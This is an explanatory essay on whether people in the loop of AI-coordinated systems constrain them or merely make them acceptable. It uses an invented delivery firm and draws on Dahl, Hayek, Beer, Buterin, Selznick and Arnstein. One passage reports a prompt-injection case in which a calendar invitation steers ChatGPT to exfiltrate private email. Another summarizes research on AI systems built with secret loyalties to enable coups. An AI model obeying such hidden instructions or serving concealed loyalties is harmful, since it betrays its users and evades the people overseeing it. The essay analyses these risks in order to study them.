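# Do people inside an AI-coordinated system control it or only make it acceptable?

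## What it means to be inside the loop and to constrain it

An AI system that coordinates work collects information about what many people are doing, computes what each of them should do next, and sends out instructions. The people who receive the instructions often also help run the system by reporting to it, approving its proposals or voting on its aims. Lawyers and engineers call a person in this position a "human in the loop". Such a person can take part in the process without affecting its outcome, even though the phrase suggests control.

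An invented delivery firm shows how much the role of a person in the loop can vary. The firm has five depots and two hundred drivers, and an AI sets every driver's route. The drivers follow these routes, and depot staff report delays, such as a late truck or a flooded road. A supervisor must approve any route change the AI proposes during the day before it reaches the driver. Every three months, a panel of nine employees votes on priorities, such as whether ending shifts on time should count for more than delivering every parcel on the promised day. The firm's people therefore have four roles: carrying out, reporting, approving and setting aims. One person may hold several (a driver can sit on the panel), and the firm could truthfully say that everyone involved is in the loop.

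### The feedback loop

The loop is a feedback loop, an idea from control engineering. In the *Introduction* (2006) to their textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray describe a controller that senses what a system is doing, compares this with the desired behavior, computes a correction and acts on it. Their household example is the thermostat, which measures a building's temperature, compares the reading with a set point (the temperature somebody chose on the dial), switches the heating on or off according to the difference, and then measures again.

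The delivery firm runs the same cycle, and each role touches a different part of it.

| Role | Part of the loop | What the person might change |
|---|---|---|
| Depot staff report delays | Measurement | The data from which the AI computes routes |
| The panel votes on priorities | Goal | What counts as a good route |
| Supervisors approve changes | The step between comparison and action | Whether a particular correction takes effect |
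| Drivers carry out routes | Action | Whether the van follows the route |

The coordinator does the comparing, not anyone on the staff. The coordinator is whatever gathers the reports and issues the instructions. In this firm it is an AI, but it can also be a group of managers or a ministry, as in Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to coordinate nationalized factories by telex and computer.

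A person can affect the loop without controlling it. A thermostat's sensor affects the heating, but it exercises no judgment and doesn't decide how warm the house should be. A depot clerk who passes on each truck's arrival time is in much the same position. A clerk who decides which delays to report has more influence, because a different judgment would send the drivers somewhere else.

Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give the example of an elevator. No human has been in the loop since the elevator operators left if the task is only to move the car in answer to a call, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. They argue that lawmakers usually draw the loop tightly, around one person who takes part in one particular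 decision, and do not ask whether that person can have any effect. A loop drawn this way includes the firm's supervisors but not its panel, although the panel may do more to determine where the vans go. The researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out a similar gap in the European Union's data protection law. The law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automation, but the restriction covers only the last step, so software that narrows the choices before a human makes the final one can fall outside it.

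### Constraint

People constrain a system if it would have acted differently had they judged differently. This test goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so it would seem mad to call this power. A policeman who directs cars left or right at a junction where most go straight ahead does have power, because the cars go where they otherwise would not.

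Dahl turns this into a measure. Let *p*₁ be the probability of some response if a person acts, and *p*₂ the probability of the same response if the person does not. The amount of power is the difference:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99 in 100 chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over his holiday reading, *M*, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the probabilities were equal, *M* would be zero and the professor would have no power over his reading.

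Dahl confined the definition to relations among people, but the arithmetic also works for a program because it needs only the probabilities of an outcome. Suppose the delivery AI proposes a shortcut over an icy hill. If the supervisor objects, the firm drops the shortcut with probability 0.8. If the supervisor doesn't object, the firm drops it with probability 0.1, perhaps because the weather turns. The supervisor's power over the shortcut, *M*, is 0.7. Now suppose the software sends every rejected shortcut to other supervisors in turn until one approves. The approval screen looks the same, but the first supervisor's objection no longer makes a difference. Both probabilities are 0.1, so *M* is zero.

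A test of whether people constrain a system must compare what happens when they judge one way with what happens when they judge another. Testing what happens when the people are removed would be misleading. A delivery firm could not deliver anything without its drivers, but drivers who have to follow every turn on the screen do not constrain the system that directs them.

Records of approvals or votes seldom settle whether people constrain a system. Dahl found this when he and two colleagues ranked thirty-four US senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Roughly, they measured how much more likely a bill was to pass when a senator voted for it than when the same senator voted against it. But a senator with no position of his own who always guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. The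 Senate has power over the chameleon, but he has none over the Senate. To identify him, researchers would need to know what senators did before the vote. Dahl doubted that many such records exist, even for a body as well documented as the Senate.

It is similarly hard to tell how much the firm's supervisors constrain the AI. If they approve 98 of every 100 changes, they may be clicking through a list, or the developers may have trained the AI on past refusals so that it no longer proposes what supervisors would reject. In the second case, the supervisors constrain the AI heavily even though they almost never refuse a change. Because the approval rate is the same in both cases, telling them apart would take an intervention, such as planting bad proposals to see who stops them. Experiments on people who review AI output do roughly this. Feedback makes the problem harder. Åström and Murray warn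 that each part of a closed loop influences the other, so simple reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular. Past refusals shape what the AI proposes, and repeated exposure to its proposals shapes what supervisors come to regard as normal.

Constraint in this sense is also weaker than control. Dahl's *M* can be negative. He imagines that asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn always makes the boy go swimming, so the father affects what happens but doesn't get what he asked for. In *Democratic control* (2013), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people control a state only if their influence also pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. If management lengthened shifts every time a staff panel voted to shorten them, the panel would pass a test of whether its votes made a difference, but it would fail Pettit's.

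### Legitimation

To legitimize a decision is to make it more acceptable, whether or not the decision changes. This definition uses the descriptive sense of legitimacy, one of two senses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry distinguishes. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe in it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it meets a moral standard. Pettit uses the normative sense and holds that a state is legitimate to the extent that its people control it. On his account, legitimacy without popular control is a contradiction, but in the descriptive sense an authority can be legitimate even if people don't control it.

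The effect matters because it takes less force or pay to get people to comply with an arrangement they believe is legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to regard an authority or arrangement as appropriate, proper and just. They then feel they ought to defer to its decisions, and they do so voluntarily. A delivery driver who thinks the panel gave the staff a fair hearing may accept a longer round that they would otherwise have complained about.

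A visible human may make automated decisions more acceptable. Crootof and colleagues include "justificatory" roles among those a human in the loop may serve, and they observe that the human could make a decision look more legitimate even if the explanation given is inaccurate. They cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The effect may be small, however, because the origin of the data mattered far more to people in that study than who or what made the decision.

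Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, systematically separate whether a human is in the loop, meaning that the human has some meaningful influence on particular cases, from whether a human appears to be. In one of their examples, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, pilots who seemed able to override the software tried to do so and could not save the aircraft. They still see some value in appearances. A judge in the United States must step aside from a case in which he or she merely looks partial, and the official reason is public confidence in the courts, regardless of any effect on the verdict.

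Constraint and legitimation can likewise occur together or apart. The delivery firm's approval step could work in any of these ways:

- Supervisors stop dangerous routes, the refusals hold, and the drivers know it and trust the routes more. The step constrains and legitimizes.
- Supervisors stop dangerous routes, but nobody has told the drivers that the step exists. It constrains the AI and does nothing for acceptance.
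- The software resubmits each rejected route until somebody approves it, and the firm prints a supervisor's name at the top of every route sheet. Drivers are reassured and the routes are the same as they would have been. The step only legitimizes.
- The drivers learn about the resubmissions. The name on the sheet now convinces nobody, and the step does neither.

Regulators have tried to rule out the third arrangement. Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a company cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by having somebody routinely apply the machine's output without influencing the result. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the first arrangement, people may have a good reason to accept the decisions, because somebody can stop the bad ones. Evidence that participation makes people more accepting therefore does not show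 that the participation is a sham.

### Whose control, and over what

A group can constrain a system even when hardly any single member does. On the nine-person panel, one member's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four, but the majority may well determine the firm's priorities. Conversely, each supervisor may be able to block any change at one depot, but the AI may respond by sending the same parcels through the next depot, so the supervisors together change very little about how many parcels the drivers carry. Pettit's conditions for popular control require influence to be "individualized", and a majority's power over a minority would not by itself meet that requirement.

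Dahl would say that the four roles cannot be ranked by power until we specify what the power is over. He compares his own ability to get ten students to a Friday examination with the ability of the New Haven police to prevent about half of the illegal parking near his office, and concludes that no valid formula combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. The same problem arises in comparing a supervisor who has a large effect on single routes with a panel that has a small effect on the firm's goals.

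The difference between single decisions and goals matters especially in a feedback system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches many cases and redesigns or retrains the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight.

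Being inside the loop may achieve little because feedback makes a system resilient to outside influences, a property that Åström and Murray list among its main benefits. If somebody opens a window on a cold night, the thermostat runs the heating for longer, and the room returns to the set point as far as the boiler can manage it. A supervisor's refusal to allow a shortcut can have as little effect, because the AI still seeks the cheapest plan and makes up for the lost shortcut elsewhere. Turning the thermostat's dial is different, because every later correction then aims at the new temperature.

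Even so, the people who set a goal depend on whoever defines how it is measured. Suppose the panel votes that shifts should end on time, and the AI records a shift as over when the driver hands over the last parcel, an hour before the van is back at the depot. The recorded figure will improve, but the drivers may get home no earlier.

### Three answers

In late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and many people who used to do this work now direct the agents and review their output. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight needs new forms, partly because some systems act autonomously over many steps. They warn that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so.

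There are three main views on whether people inside an AI-coordinated system constrain it. The first is that they do, because the system cannot run without their reports, work and agreement. The second is that they mainly legitimize it, by making it look as if they consented to decisions the coordinator would have reached without them. The third is that they constrain it only through power they hold from outside the system, such as money, information or legal protection that the coordinator cannot withdraw.

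Dahl calls the resources a person can use to affect others the "base" of that person's power. The delivery firm provides the supervisor's login, the seat on the panel and the job itself, and can take them back. Pettit requires that people's influence be "unconditioned", so that it does not lapse when those in power lose patience with it. The first and third answers disagree about whether influence that rests on the firm's permissions can ever meet that requirement.

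## The case that people inside the system hold it in check

The view that people constrain the system they work in rests on three arguments, any one of which could hold if the other two failed. A coordinator may depend on people for their knowledge, for its aims, or for their work and obedience, which they can withhold. The arguments about knowledge and obedience are decades old and originally concerned governments and factories.

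### What people on the spot know

The knowledge argument has four premises:

1. Coordinating work well depends on details that change from day to day and place to place.
2. The people who meet these details know them first, and much of what they know never reaches the center in time or in a usable form.
3. A coordinator can use this knowledge only if it leaves some decisions to those people or gets their active help.
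4. A coordinator that goes without the knowledge does a noticeably worse job, and whoever runs it cares about that.

If all four hold, the coordinator has to leave people some discretion, and what the system does will vary with how they use it.

Most of this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), part of a long dispute over whether a government could plan an economy from the center. Hayek argues that nobody has all the facts about resources and about what people want. These facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. If one mind had them all, planning would be a problem of pure logic, and the planner would move resources around until no further move gained anything.

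Hayek grants that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but his own examples are of more everyday knowledge. A shipper earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Somebody in a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. Hayek thinks economists overlook this kind of knowledge because they study totals, which are much steadier than the daily adjustments that produce them.

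Hayek argues that statistics cannot carry such knowledge to a planning office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A depot in the invented delivery firm might report twelve vans available, although one has a broken tail lift and can't deliver refrigerators. He concludes that a central planner has to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot".

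The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek says the price system tells him. If tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without anyone ordering them to.

Hayek's argument is for markets, and it applies less strongly to a firm's staff, because traders use what they know for their own ends while a depot clerk uses it for the firm's. Even in a market, Hayek himself says, the people guided by prices usually do not know why they are made to do what they do. They have discretion over their own small part but no say in the direction of the whole system.

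AI also makes the second premise harder to defend, because an AI coordinator doesn't have to work from totals. It can read a clerk's note about the tail lift, follow every van by satellite and recompute all the routes in seconds. Under the third premise, the coordinator can either leave the decision to the person or get that person's active help. But a clerk who helps by passing on everything may have nothing left to decide.

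A defender of the argument can still reasonably reply that some facts go unrecorded because nobody knew they would matter until a driver ran into them. Hayek's dispersed knowledge also includes people's goals, and only they know how much each one matters. For example, a driver knows how important it is to be home by six tonight, but no sensor in the van measures this, and the driver may have reasons not to tell the firm.

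Stafford Beer, the British management consultant who led the design of Project Cybersyn, came to a similar conclusion while working for a socialist government that Hayek would have opposed. In *Designing Freedom*, his 1973 Canadian radio lectures, he describes institutions as systems that need time to settle after a disturbance. He calls this the relaxation time. If each new shock arrives before the system has settled from the last, it never settles.

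Local autonomy helps by reducing how often the center has to change the plan. Suppose, for example, that a disturbance reaches the delivery firm every ten minutes, and the firm needs twenty minutes to settle after each change from the center. The plan is then always out of date. If the depots handle nine out of ten disturbances themselves, the center has to act only once every hundred minutes, which gives the firm plenty of time to settle. A faster computer would shorten the calculation, but two hundred drivers would still have to read their new instructions, turn around and find their way through unfamiliar streets.

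Beer relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it faces. A head office has too few, so the operating units have to supply the rest. In the organization he designed in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the units handle their own problems, and senior management intervenes only as much as needed to hold the organization together. In this design, managers who take away the units' autonomy make the organization less stable.

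The same reasoning limits autonomy. If one depot hoards the spare vans, it disrupts the other four, and Beer's center would have grounds to intervene. His argument therefore supports a unit's discretion over how it does its work much more strongly than it supports any say in the purpose of the whole organization.

### A few human judgments, many AIs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, starts from what people want. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025), he proposes that people supply a small number of carefully considered judgments, and that many competing AIs extend these to a much larger number of decisions. The argument runs:

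1. People are the authority on their own aims, but they don't have the attention to make every decision.
2. Their careful judgments on a small sample are enough to show which AI would serve those aims in the remaining cases.
3. Many independent builders compete to match the judgments, and none of them can predict or choose the sample.
4. The system acts on the result.

It follows that people can direct far more decisions than they could ever look at.

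A staff member of the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, explains the mechanism in *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* through a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100. The scheme can fill in the other 900 as follows:

1. The teacher publishes the rules, including how she will score the entries and what she will pay.
2. Anyone may enter an AI model, or a team of people and AIs. Each entry grades all 1,000 assignments.
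3. The teacher draws 100 assignments at random and grades them herself. The entrants don't know beforehand which ones she will draw.
4. She compares each entry with her own grades on those 100. The closer the match, the more its builder earns.
5. The best entry, or an average that gives the better entries more weight, sets the other 900 grades.

The teacher does well on the test of constraint. If she had graded spelling more strictly in her 100 assignments, a different entry would have won, and grades would have changed on hundreds of assignments she never read.

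In Buterin's main application, a jury takes the teacher's place and the question is how to divide money among open-source software projects. Jurors find it hard to say that a project deserves 0.4 percent of a fund. They can more easily compare two projects and say that one contributed, for instance, four times as much as the other. A simple way to score the entries is to take logarithms of the ratios, so that doubling counts the same anywhere on the scale, and to square the gap:

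error = (log₂ of the model's ratio − log₂ of the juror's ratio)²

If the juror's ratio is 4, a model that answers 2 has an error of (1 − 2)² = 1. A model that rates the projects equal has an error of (0 − 2)² = 4. Each model's rank depends on its total error across all the jurors' comparisons.

The draw has to be random because a builder who knew the sample could match the jury there and cheat everywhere else. Random checks work better against widespread cheating than against a single altered grade. If an entry inflates the grades of 20 of the 1,000 students, the chance that the teacher's 100 include at least one of them is about 88 percent. If it inflates only one grade, the chance is 10 percent. Buterin added a remedy in September 2025. Anyone could trigger a spot check of a model, and a human jury would then evaluate the model, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin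 calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*. A student who hears of a suspicious grade could then have it examined.

Buterin objects to governing lasting institutions by giving one AI the jury's instructions and letting it decide everything. He expects many groups to do this because it is simpler, and he thinks it may be good enough for everyday purposes. But he thinks lasting institutions need simple rules that favor no particular person or outcome, that anyone can inspect, and that seldom change. A large language model meets none of these requirements. Its training leaves it with preferences that nobody chose. Even if its developer publishes its internal numbers, people can't tell from them what it will do. It is also enormously complex, and a newer model replaces it within months. Buterin would therefore keep the rules simple and fixed, and let AIs act under them as participants whom anyone can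 replace.

Another of Buterin's reasons is security. In September 2025 the entrepreneur Eito Miyamura showed that an attacker could hide commands in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked ChatGPT for help preparing for the day, it read the invitation, and the commands could make it search the victim's private email and send out what it found. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes Buterin's conclusion that if one AI allocates funding, people will put hidden instructions to send them all the money "in as many places as they can". Attackers can tailor those instructions to a single known model, but in an open contest they would have to fool many different models, and rival builders could earn money by noticing the trick.

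Since then Buterin has extended the objection to the companies that build AI. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes the plan for well-meaning laboratories to build very powerful AI before anyone else and use the lead to make it safe. He says he has only "medium confidence" in his views. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he fears that a narrow coalition of executives, policymakers and national authorities would end up governing AI, and he would prefer publicly available models, distributed defenses and international oversight. A decisive lead for one company could also weaken his funding mechanism, because most entrants might submit versions of that company's model, and the jury would be choosing among near copies.

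In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each member of an organization run through a blockchain a private AI agent to vote on their behalf. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes the problem he started from as a shortage of attention. Members may face thousands of proposals, and the usual solution is to delegate their votes, which leaves them with little influence. The agent, trained on its owner's writing and stated values, would vote on routine matters and consult its owner when a decision is important or the owner's preference is unclear. Buterin also suggested AI tools that summarize debates and find common ground, and markets that reward people for good proposals.

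The teacher's contest tests every entry against fresh human judgments, but a personal agent's votes get that test only if its owner looks at them, and people use these agents so they don't have to look. Asking the owner in doubtful cases helps if the agent recognizes which cases are doubtful, but an agent won't ask when it is confidently wrong about its owner.

Two days before he proposed the agents, Buterin warned against letting AI run for long without human correction. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him as telling the developer of an autonomous agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. He wrote that the immediate result is worthless output instead of solutions to people's problems. A voting agent that checks with its owner once a year would also have a long feedback distance.

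### What rulers and firms cannot do without

The indispensability argument doesn't require people to know anything special or to answer anyone's questions. Its premises are:

1. Whoever runs a state or a firm needs many other people to carry out the work.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. Enough of them would refuse some orders, and would do so together.
4. The people at the top cannot replace them quickly, and know it.

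Under these conditions, the people at the top avoid giving orders that others would refuse, so the check can work for years without anyone refusing. The argument depends heavily on the second and third premises, because a firm can need drivers who never refuse anything.

The political scientist Gene Sharp gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), building on an idea from the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie. Sharp holds that rulers get all their power from other people, who supply such things as labor, skills, money, materials and acceptance of the ruler's authority. Even the ability to punish depends on police officers and soldiers who obey. Sharp says people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest, a sense of duty, identification with the ruler, indifference and a lack of confidence that they can resist. None of these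 makes obedience automatic. When German officers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, civil servants refused to work for them and workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within a week.

By this reasoning, replacing people with machines weakens the check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the reasoning to whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. If AI does the work and provides the revenue, that reason weakens. This can happen without anyone planning it or seizing power, because firms and governments that rely more on AI outcompete those that rely on people, and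 each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. People may keep the vote, but the paper argues that their formal rights are likely to protect them less once the state no longer needs them.

A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a company could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The proposed remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

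*Liberty by Design*, an online work on automation and political freedom, makes the same point about ordinary institutions. Organizations often avoid illegal acts because an employee might refuse to take part or might alert the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. These restraints are not in an organization's rules, so people who automate its work may not notice that they are removing them.

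People can lose the power to check a system well before the last of them is replaced. Suppose the delivery firm has to run 150 routes a day and employs 200 drivers. If 51 drivers refuse, about a quarter, it can't run every route. If the firm replaces 100 drivers with self-driving vans, it still takes 51 refusals to stop it, but that is now more than half of the remaining drivers. Once it has 150 self-driving vans, it can run every route even if the last 50 drivers all refuse. Those drivers still go to work, so a visitor might well think the firm depends on them.

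If refusal no longer works, people might hold power through AI systems of their own. The blogger Michael Dickens considers this possibility for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026). He argues that coups and dictatorships are less of a danger today because power is spread fairly evenly, and the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. With superintelligence, he argues, people would keep their civil liberties only if those who control it allowed them to. Dickens thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced by giving everyone an AI to protect their interests, but he warns that spreading such AI widely also raises the risk of catastrophe from competition. He would most prefer to pause frontier AI development.

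### What would have to be true

The knowledge argument holds only if people keep learning things faster than the coordinator can learn them by watching. Every time a driver leaves the planned route for a good reason, the AI can record the detour and propose it next time, so drivers who use their discretion may gradually make it unnecessary. The argument also holds only if mistakes hurt whoever runs the system. If customers have nowhere else to go, a firm can ignore what its depot staff know without losing them.

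For Buterin's mechanism to work, the sampled cases have to resemble the ones the AIs will decide, and the jurors have to reach their own judgments before an AI suggests an answer. Somebody must also choose the questions, draw the sample and pay the winners. If the coordinator does all this, it can limit the jury to questions where any answer suits it. The jury's verdict must also bind the coordinator, even when the coordinator would prefer a different one.

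Even if the system needs people as a group, the indispensability argument holds only if each of them can recognize an order worth refusing, trust that enough others will refuse too, and live with the consequences. They also have to act while the system still needs them. The drivers at the delivery firm could stop the firm when it had 100 self-driving vans, but they would have had to object to the next 50 before those arrived.

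## The case that their presence mainly makes central steering acceptable

The delivery firm's best time to win over its drivers is before the next fifty self-driving vans arrive, while a strike could still stop the rollout. Management might offer the most respected driver a seat on the planning committee, hold meetings about the change, and ask supervisors to sign off on each stage.

People who think participation mainly legitimizes central steering would expect each of these steps to help management at a different point. Before a decision, the committee seat can turn a possible opponent into a partner. During the discussion, the meetings let people take part without giving them any power to change the plan. If something goes wrong later, management can blame the supervisor who signed. And if a court or a regulator asks whether the system is fit to use, management can point to the people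 in it. Managers can do all this without bad faith, because they may sincerely want advice and still collect it in a way that doesn't change their plans.

### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

The sociologist Philip Selznick described how organizations absorb possible opponents in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the agency in 1933 to dam the Tennessee River, control floods, generate electricity and make fertilizer in a poor region covering parts of seven states. The agency had what it called a "grass roots" policy of working through state and local institutions where it could, instead of sending in federal staff. David Lilienthal, one of its first three directors, presented this as proof that a large federal project could be democratic.

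For its farm program, the agency turned to the land-grant colleges, which taught agriculture, and to their extension services, whose agents advised farmers in every county. The agency supplied fertilizer, and the county agents organized local farmers' associations to test it. By the middle of 1949, farmers' cooperatives that grew out of this work served 115 of the valley's 125 counties.

Selznick called the policy co-optation. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, a thesis on his theory of organizations, quotes his definition of it as absorbing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, one of the two forms he described, an organization gives some members of the public visible positions because it needs the public to accept its authority or needs a convenient way of reaching people. The farmers' associations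 had positions of this kind. Their members helped run the fertilizer tests, and their neighbors saw them as sharing responsibility for the program, but they had little power and did not set its policy.

In informal co-optation, an organization gives real power to a group that is strong enough to harm it. This usually happens quietly, since few agencies want to advertise that they have given way. The land-grant colleges had this strength because they had friends in Congress and close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers. The agency let the colleges run its farm program, and people loyal to them came to dominate its agriculture department.

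They then used that position to influence other decisions. The agency helped keep a rival federal soil conservation service out of the valley and gave little support to another federal body that helped tenant farmers and the rural poor. It had at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public use, but it changed this policy after the agriculture department pressed it to buy as little as possible. The colleges that served Black students had almost no part in the program. Selznick concluded, in a passage Betz quotes, that the agency had adapted less to the people in general than to existing institutions with "the power to smooth or block its way".

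Some writers on management have openly recommended co-optation. In a 1979 *Harvard Business Review* article, John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger listed it among the ways to deal with employees who resist a change. The manager gives one of the group's leaders a key role in designing the change. Kotter and Schlesinger did not regard this as participation, because the manager wants the leader's endorsement, not their advice. They also warned that the leader might use the role to push the change in a direction the manager dislikes.

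That is roughly what happened in the Tennessee Valley, so Selznick's case complicates the view it is usually cited to support. The colleges pass Dahl's test of power, because the agency would probably have gone on buying public shorelines if they had wanted it to. Only the farmers in the local associations fit the description of people who lend their names to a program and change little.

A defender can reply that the agency gave up what it cared about least. Farm groups that were content with the farm program defended the agency in Congress, and it kept control of the dams and the electricity. This is a fair reading, but it could make the theory impossible to refute, because a defender could say that participants who change nothing are there for show and that any change they do make is a concession the center needed to survive. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance which decisions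 matter to the center and then check whether participants ever changed them. The shorelines are a hard case, because some of the agency's own planners had wanted the wide strips and lost.

The agency also may not have had a single center. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of its early years and of Selznick's book, explains the agency's development through New Deal conflicts, networks of policymakers and ruthless domination. If that is right, co-optation may have served one faction inside the agency at the expense of another.

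### A ladder of participation

The farmers' associations at least had work to do, whereas in pseudo-participation people take part in a procedure that cannot change a decision already made. The best-known guide to telling this apart from real influence is *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal program to rebuild poor neighborhoods. She asks whether participants have "the real power needed to affect the outcome of the process" and arranges the possibilities on eight rungs, from the least power to the most.

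| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on committees to win their support | Residents sign a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service center, then find that it only refers them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | A father complains that his baby died after a hospital sent it home, and the local agency invites him to child-care sessions |
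| 3. Informing | Officials explain and residents listen | In Providence, an official defends putting four of six playgrounds in the white half of a neighborhood with a technical talk few can follow, and the residents endorse the plan |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | In New Haven, officials ask 300 people for a show of hands on each part of a proposal they have already written |
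| 5. Placation | Residents advise or hold a few seats, and officials decide | A few hand-picked poor residents join a board that can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | In Philadelphia, residents hold five of eleven seats, and the city must negotiate disagreements with them before it submits a plan |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto | In New Haven, a neighborhood corporation gets eleven of twenty-one seats and most of the planning money |
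| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the program, and outsiders must bargain to change its terms | In Alabama, a farmers' cooperative elects two poor Black farmers from each of ten counties to its board |

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation classes the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as "nonparticipation" and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as "tokenism". She judged that the vast majority of Model Cities programs were at placation or below. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared significant power with residents. None could reach citizen control, because federal law left the final decision to the elected city council.

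The lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder give officials evidence they can use. After a survey or a hearing, officials can show that they took the required steps, and the answers may even support their plans. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers did not know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suspects that the playgrounds would have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Similarly, an AI that asks drivers what start time they prefer could get true answers and never find out that they wanted shorter routes.

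People may have more influence on a given occasion than their rung on Arnstein's ladder suggests. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare and salary checks, often when nobody else in the neighborhood would. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, yet it changed the plan because the planners were willing to listen. Arnstein, who tells this story, objects that consultation gives no assurance of such a result. The ladder therefore measures how far people can count on having influence.

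Sham participation can also backfire by bringing opponents together and giving them a common grievance. New Haven appears twice in the table because the show of hands, after a long history of similar meetings, led residents to demand control of the program, and they won a majority on its board. In all but one of the fifteen or so cities that shared power, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. Some of them had learned from earlier programs how officials used committees.

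Some mayors boasted in private that they hired militant Black leaders to silence them and ruin their standing in their own communities. For this reason, Arnstein warns against reading too much into a single feature of a program. A city can hire poor residents at any rung of her ladder of participation, either to buy them off or because it needs their skills, and the two may look the same from outside.

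### Where the blame goes

Participation can also protect the center from blame after a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed how much water was left, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators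 made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

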